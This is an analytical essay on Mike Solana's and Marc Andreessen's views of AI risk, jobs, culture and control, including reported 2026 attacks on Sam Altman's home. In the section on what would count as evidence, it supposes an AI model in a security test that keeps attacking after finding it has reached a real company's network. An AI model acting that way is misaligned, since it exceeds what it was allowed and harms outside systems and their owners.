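Solana shared the anger, but he ended by criticising his own side. He had watched the industry compare Altman to Steve Jobs and then to Jesus Christ, while hardly anyone asked what it would mean for Microsoft to control such a powerful technology. He worried about censorship and competition, as part of his general argument that AI centralises power. "Our own cult, perhaps?" he wrote. He wanted to know why everyone was cheering, though he still thought Microsoft would probably have been a better owner than the "well-meaning" rationalists.

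### Group psychology and the truth of a belief

Solana argues that any small, insular group with its own culture falls prey to the same irrational psychology, whatever it calls itself. This weakens his claim that fear of AI is a cult, because the same argument would apply to venture capitalists and start-up founders, and it can't establish which group is right about AI.

The cult claim has one legitimate use, which is to help outsiders decide how much weight to give agreement among people who fear AI. Most people cannot judge the technical arguments and have to rely on how many informed people accept them. If a hundred people took their belief from the same few blog posts and would lose friends by dropping it, an outsider can reasonably count their agreement as little more than one person's. This does not weaken the arguments themselves, which still need to be answered.

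It also matters how many of the people worried about AI are outside the group. Altman signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Solana thinks Altman needed effective altruists to build OpenAI and went "off to church" to win them over. That may be so, and none of these three is disinterested. Hinton's concern is harder to explain this way, since he made his name long before the rationalists existed.

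By 2025 the charge had extended to the funding of work on AI risk. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that David Sacks, then Donald Trump's adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of the technology on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced more than $1 billion in spending on AI risk to a small circle of donors. That money helps explain how a niche worry came to have so many institutes. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that rich people agreeing that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". He also pointed out that most people who dislike AI worry about cheating, bias and jobs, and that the donors' money was not mainly meant to publicise those concerns.

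### The attacks on Altman's home

Solana's warning that someone would get hurt nearly came true three years later. Police say that at about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco and set a gate on fire. Less than an hour later, he allegedly struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026), in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, reported that he was carrying a document about "our impending extinction" from AI. Local prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and other crimes. In July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, and new details about his mental health had emerged by then, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov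 cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

Two days after the firebombing, police arrested two other people on suspicion of firing a gun at Altman's home. That attack appears unrelated, according to The AI Daily Brief's *AI Populism Turns Violent* (2026).

The newsletter also paraphrases later posts by Andreessen and Solana. Andreessen said people who preach an apocalypse cult bear moral and legal responsibility for their followers' violence. Solana objected to news outlets sharing pictures of Altman's house while attacks were going on, and said this contributed to the violence.

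If the allegations are true, the firebomber was the sort of person Solana had in mind in 2023, someone who took the talk of extinction literally and acted alone. The campaign group PauseAI said that he had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence, though one was flagged as ambiguous. He had no role in the group. He allegedly wrote in his document that he must "lead by example and show that I am fully sincere in my message". This is uncomfortably close to Solana's test of sincerity, by which only the bombers really believe. It is a bad test to popularise, though nothing suggests that the accused man had read Solana.

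Responsibility for the attack is less clear than Andreessen suggests. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan told "the doomers" to look at what they had helped incite, and that others replied that AI executives also talk about disaster. Altman himself wrote after the attack that fear of AI was justified. Days earlier, someone had fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a data centre, and left a note that opposed data centres but did not mention extinction. People evidently also turn violent over AI for more ordinary reasons.

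Some critics made narrower points. The writer Dean Ball argued that certainty makes arguments about extinction prone to stirring up violence, and a pseudonymous accelerationist complained that the doomers condemned violence mainly because it would not work. Several of them did argue that way, including the researcher David Krueger, who said that terrorism would discredit the movement. But Agustín Covarrubias, who runs a non-profit that recruits people to work on AI risk, told reporters that violence is wrong whatever the cause, and that preventing radicalisation had to be "an active, ongoing effort". Ball's point about certainty still holds. Yudkowsky had described everyone's death as "the obvious thing that would happen", and a writer who says this so flatly should expect a few readers to draw conclusions that he would reject.

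None of this bears on whether AI is dangerous. People have also committed violence over climate change and abortion, and that violence doesn't show which side is right in either dispute.

### What would count as evidence

Solana said that real evidence could change his mind, but he did not say what would count. To be useful, the evidence would have to be something smaller that came before an apocalypse. For example, suppose a company asks a model to break into a mock computer network as a security test, but someone has mistakenly connected the network to the internet. The model encounters signs that it has reached a real company's system, and it continues the attack.

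That would fall well short of the "actual, impending, literal apocalypse" that Solana asked for. People would have told the model to attack and made the mistake with the network, so human error would explain a large part of what happened. But it would still count against Andreessen's picture of AI as code that people simply control. The model could do something its makers did not want just by continuing when it had reason to stop, without any hatred or survival instinct. That is closer to Dwarkesh Patel's worry about accidents than to Andreessen's killer robots.

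An absence of disasters would also be hard to interpret. A model may do no serious harm because its makers trained it well, or because it is not yet capable of much harm. Developers are working to make models more capable, and good training might carry over to those models, but the inability to do harm would not.

Solana's test is too blunt for this kind of evidence because he asked only what would justify airstrikes. Much less evidence would justify outside audits or the transparency he wanted in 2023. There is good reason to want that transparency, because outsiders can hardly tell a well-trained model from a merely weak one unless companies show them how they test it.

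## Where Solana differs from Andreessen

Solana's call for transparency in April 2023 followed two articles in which he worried less about extinction than about who would control AI and who would still earn a living. He published "Demonic" in Pirate Wires on 21 September 2022, about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. "Chaos (A Future History of Artificial Intelligence)" appeared around the second week of January 2023, judging by Solana's treatment of the entrepreneur Joshua Browder's plan to send an AI lawyer into court as that week's news. Both articles came before Andreessen's two essays, so Solana was not answering them. He mentions Andreessen only once, when recounting an argument about AI writing.

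### Paid work

The title "Demonic" refers to a picture of a haunted-looking woman with sunken eyes. An artist called Supercomposite got it by asking an image generator for the opposite of a description, then for the opposite of the result. Solana is interested in how quickly people gave the technology a mythology, though he doesn't claim that AI has opened a gateway to hell. He then asks what AI will do to people who write, draw and design for money.

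Solana expects a lot of good from AI. A writer who can't draw could make comics with a model that had learned from the greatest artists, and an animator could turn a script into a whole series. Viewers might order a 27th season of *Stranger Things* to suit their own tastes. Solana hoped to train a model on his own articles and finish in an hour work that used to take him ten or twelve. But he argues that unlimited supply must push the price of most creative work close to zero, and that many people who used to make a living from it no longer will.

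Solana's example doesn't do much to support his argument. The journalist Charlie Warzel illustrated an article about the broadcaster Alex Jones with an AI image, and illustrators were furious. Solana says Warzel would never have paid one of them anyway. A few lines later he says the days of commissioning art for such articles are numbered, which suggests that somebody had been paying for it.

In his June essay, Andreessen says the creative arts will enter a golden age because AI will let artists, writers and film-makers realise their ideas faster and on a larger scale. Solana agrees about the near future but disagrees about what will happen to artists' incomes, which Andreessen covers only in his general argument about jobs. He says that fear of mass unemployment rests on the "lump of labour" fallacy, the idea that there is a fixed amount of work for people and machines to share. When machines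 make goods cheaper, people spend what they save on other things, and new industries hire workers to supply them. He points out that after two decades of warnings about outsourcing and automation, the world had more jobs at higher wages in late 2019 than ever before.

Both could be right, because an economy can add jobs while illustrators lose theirs. But in "Chaos" Solana extends his forecast to call centres, accounting, software and nearly all legal work. He also remarks that AI's supporters tend to deny that it will replace workers while citing that replacement as a benefit. Andreessen did much the same five months later. He called the fear of job loss a fallacy, then imagined machines replacing all existing human labour and said we should be so lucky, since prices would fall to almost nothing.

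Andreessen's argument is weakest where it moves from new demand to new jobs. Demand creates work for people only where they are better or cheaper than AI. He replies that if AI took the new jobs too, the cycle would repeat, but then he is predicting only low prices, which are little use to someone with no income. Economists argue more convincingly that, because computing power is limited, companies would use AI where it was most valuable and hire people for the rest, even if AI were better at everything. That would keep people in work, though perhaps at much lower wages.

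The evidence on jobs is mixed. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou (2023) studied the freelance site Upwork and found that after ChatGPT's release, freelancers in the exposed occupations got about 2 per cent fewer jobs and earned about 5 per cent less. They also found signs that the best freelancers suffered more, whereas Solana expected AI to amplify the best. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) found a 13 per cent relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, but no such fall among older workers. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) found no measurable effect on pay or hours in eleven exposed occupations. All three studies cover weaker models than those of 2026, so the Danish result is only mildly reassuring. I think that Solana was right about the direction for freelance writers, and that nobody has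 yet settled the larger question.

### Whether culture would freeze

Solana considers cultural stagnation a deeper problem than the lost income that causes it. The subtitle of "Demonic", as Pirate Wires (2026) lists it, includes "how to freeze a world in time". He argues that no talented person will enter a trade in which a robot does adequate work for a thousandth of the price. But the robot learned from work people made when the trade still paid. Once people stop making new work, it keeps recombining old material, and culture stays roughly where it was. Solana compares this to *The Matrix*, where the simulated world is stuck in 1999. He exempts fine art, because he thinks its value stopped depending on technical skill when the camera arrived.

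The history of the camera also gives good reason to doubt Solana. Photography took away much of the demand for painted portraits, and painters later invented Impressionism and Cubism. People also make a great deal of music and fiction without pay, and a writer who can use AI to make a comic without an artist may well produce something new. Solana's argument is stronger for crafts that take years of paid practice, such as animation, because if fewer people can start out in them, fewer will eventually master them.

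One experiment found something like the effect he feared. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) offered some writers story ideas from an AI model. Readers rated these writers' stories as more creative, but the stories were also more alike. The stories were very short, though, and the experiment can't show what will happen to a culture over decades.

Solana also asks whether AI companies owe money to the people whose work trained their models. Many engineers say no, because human artists copy one another too. Solana replies that somebody must have made the originals. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether a company has to pay for learning from them, and he admits he has no clear answer. Andreessen's firm, a16z, took a clear position in October 2023, when it told the US Copyright Office that making AI developers bear the cost of copyright liability would kill or significantly hamper the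 technology.

### Graham, Andreessen and AI writing

Solana writes in "Chaos" that the exchange began when Paul Graham, an essayist and co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, seemed to imply that journals should ban AI-generated text, or at least credit the machine as an author. Later that day, Andreessen commented that AI would only make people better writers and that a golden age of language was coming. Graham answered that he would never use AI to write, because good writers don't express themselves in someone else's words.

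Solana calls this a fair point but doesn't take Graham's side. He asks whether a model trained on his own articles would really give him someone else's words. He doesn't know whether he should be ashamed to use one, but he is sure that people will use them.

His idea weakens Graham's objection, but it conflicts with the argument in "Demonic". A model of Solana would keep writing as he did in its training data, and if he mostly polished its drafts, his writing might stop changing. Andreessen's prediction depends on how people use the tool, since they may improve if they ask it to find holes in their drafts but may not if it writes the drafts for them.

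### Who controls the machines

Solana thinks AI lawyers would be "an obvious good", since everyone could have excellent representation at almost no cost. Browder's company, DoNotPay, was a poor test of this idea. It dropped the courtroom plan within weeks, after warnings from state bar officials. In 2024 it agreed to pay $193,000 to settle Federal Trade Commission charges that it had never tested whether its "robot lawyer" performed as well as a human one. The idea doesn't depend on DoNotPay's claims, since anyone can now ask a chatbot to explain a lease.

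Solana worries about what an AI lawyer has learned. He argues that an AI can only interpret the law on the basis of earlier interpretations, so somebody has to choose which ones. He sees no compromise between the late Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia, who read the Constitution by its original meaning, and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, whose approach he calls ad hoc. He seems to prefer Scalia's. He expects the same hidden choices in AI teachers, doctors, content moderators and driverless cars. He calls this "veiled moderation", in which programmers rule through a machine that looks impartial.

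Solana concludes that AI is a centralising technology, because powerful models are very expensive and a handful of people control them. He writes that the only alignment that matters is between those people and everyone else.

In his June essay, Andreessen says that AI's owners won't keep its benefits to themselves, because they profit most by selling it to everyone. His example is Tesla, which sold an expensive sports car first and used the money to develop cheaper cars. He adds that Microsoft and Google were already giving away state-of-the-art AI.

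Andreessen's answer is a good one about access, but Solana was asking about control. Everyone could have a free chatbot while three companies decided what it would say. Prices suggest that Andreessen was right about access and Solana was right about control. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the cost of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) between November 2022 and October 2024. Building the best models remained very expensive. The 2024 edition estimated the computing cost of training at about $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

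Andreessen worries about control too, but he blames the people who want to police or regulate AI. His remedies are competition and open-source models. These would help a customer who dislikes one lawyer bot's politics and can switch to another, but they would do less for a defendant whose judge uses AI or a child whose school has bought the software. Solana's point would also still apply if there were no activists or regulators, because somebody would still have to choose the training data.

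Solana goes too far, however, in saying that only one kind of alignment matters. The values of a company's owners decide what its AI does only if the AI does what they want, and getting it to do so is the problem alignment researchers work on. Solana set extinction aside because even the doomers thought it was some way off. In "Chaos" he jokes that Yudkowsky's latest view leaves us "at least five years or so", or until about 2028.

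### The missing vision

In "Chaos", Solana accuses "techno optimists", without naming any, of an "abject failure" to offer a compelling vision of a future in which advanced AI dominates. He says most AI companies haven't even stated a business goal and assume that something so valuable will make money somehow. He therefore expects "neutral chaos", a huge disruption with no particular purpose that helps some people and ruins others, rather than a robot heaven or a robot hell.

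Solana had also changed his mind about *Her*, a film he loved, in which a man falls for a kindly AI. He had spent years asking for more hopeful stories, and he used to think of *Her* as the hopeful opposite of *Ex Machina*, in which an AI kills its inventor. Now he thought both films were flawed because they are only about whether the machine will be nice or mean. He found that *Her* left out most of the future, since its hero still writes for a living in a world where AI could do his job millions of times faster.

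Andreessen's essays came later and only partly answer the complaint. In June he described tutors, assistants and new medicines. In the manifesto he imagined 50 billion people on Earth and more on other planets, and he wrote that abundance leaves people free to choose how to live. That is more than Solana had been offered, but it mostly lists what people would have and doesn't explain what an ordinary adult would do all day once AI could do the work. This question is especially hard for Andreessen because he rejects a universal basic income on the ground that people were meant to be useful and productive.

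People can have a vision of what they want from a technology without forecasting what they will get. A defender of markets could still object that nobody in 1890 could have described the electrified world, or needed to. Solana partly agrees, since he calls the combined effects of AI impossible to predict. His own forecast also has a gap. He mocks science fiction in which flying laser robots hunt the poor, because a society with such machines would have enough energy to abolish poverty, but then he needs to explain why AI would bring dystopia for some. The likely reason is that a few people would control the abundance, but he doesn't make that connection.

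### Slop and companions

Two years later Solana returned to culture with "Slop World" (19 March 2025), about paid influencers, foreign bot armies and, in the words of its subtitle, "a biblical flood of AI-generated content" (Pirate Wires, 2025). In his review of the year that December, he wrote that not much of the internet seemed real any more (Pirate Wires, 2025). In "Demonic" he had feared that abundant AI content would be stale, but now he feared that nobody could tell who, if anyone, was behind it. AI is only part of this problem, since people were paying influencers and running fake accounts long before ChatGPT.

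"Goonpocalypse", whose title plays on internet slang for compulsive use of pornography, followed on 22 July. Solana had tried Ani, a flirtatious anime companion launched by Elon Musk's company xAI. He found parts of the conversation "bizarrely natural" and admitted that Ani had made him blush (Pirate Wires, 2025). He compared himself to Oppenheimer watching the first atomic blast. The subtitle blames technology's isolating tendencies and says that "the absence of a future vision paves tech's road to hell" (Pirate Wires, 2025).

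Andreessen, by contrast, wrote in his June essay that infinitely patient and sympathetic AI would make the world "warmer and nicer", and that an empathetic AI friend helps people cope with adversity. Ani is patient and sympathetic too, but as Solana noticed, xAI designed it to hold a user's attention for as long as possible, which a friend would not always try to do.

Much depends on how common such use is. In *AI Companion Piece*, the blogger thezvi asks whether a "goonpocalypse" is coming and answers "mostly no", because people mostly use companions for things other than romance or erotica, though this could change. Solana's diagnosis is also doubtful, and a simpler explanation is that companions sell. Musk's company made Ani even though he has about the most elaborate vision of the future in the industry, including a city on Mars.

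Solana offered a vision of his own that year in "Golden Age", which proposed new cities on federal land with few regulations, plentiful housing, high-speed rail and plants to process rare earth metals. According to Pirate Wires's paraphrase, his colleague Blake Dodge, reporting from a technology policy forum, asked what its speakers could produce besides crushing enemies. Solana's cities are more concrete than most of the manifesto. As he summarises it, though, the plan is about construction, and one could fairly ask him the same question he asked the optimists about life with advanced AI.

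### Solana in 2026

By the end of 2025 Solana was paying more attention to AI's opponents. In his Pirate Wires review he said communists hate Waymo's driverless cars, and predicted that such cars and data centres would remain a "main character" in 2026. Pirate Wires had just run an article arguing that data centres use far less water than people think. Another of its writers later mapped the noise from America's 25 largest data centres and called the noise problem very solvable.

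Solana continued in this direction in 2026, complaining about the press after the attacks on Altman's home and mocking the anti-AI movement in an August post. He maintains that the average person isn't scared of AI.

That was becoming hard to defend. In September, Siegler (2026) wrote in *AI's "No Fate" Future* that fear of human extinction was "going mainstream", that his family kept messaging him about it, and that the US president was calling in to technology conferences to calm people down. Siegler is not a doomer himself, and thinks nobody knows whether AI will end humanity. His family's messages are weak evidence of public opinion, but the president's calls are stronger evidence, because presidents don't usually spend time trying to calm a fear that few voters have.

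Opposition to data centres had also spread well beyond communists. Stratechery's *2026.46* (2026) reports that data centres were by far the most common subject of campaign advertisements in Wisconsin that autumn, and that candidates of both parties accused their opponents of supporting data centres. This is an impression from watching a lot of baseball on television, not a count. Voters can also oppose a data centre over noise or electricity bills without fearing AI. Still, Solana's kind of mockery is an odd response to a movement that both parties want to join.

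Solana's caution about AI started with culture. In April 2023 he wrote that he had been warning of AI's risks for about a year, and his warnings in "Demonic" and "Chaos" had mostly been about lost pay, stale art and powerful owners. Extinction became a main subject for him that spring because Yudkowsky had proposed airstrikes. He was still strongly worried about culture in July 2025. His 2026 remarks are mostly about the people who oppose AI, though he could mock them and still hate slop. But the August post gives little hint that he had once advised the industry to "tread forward with some caution".
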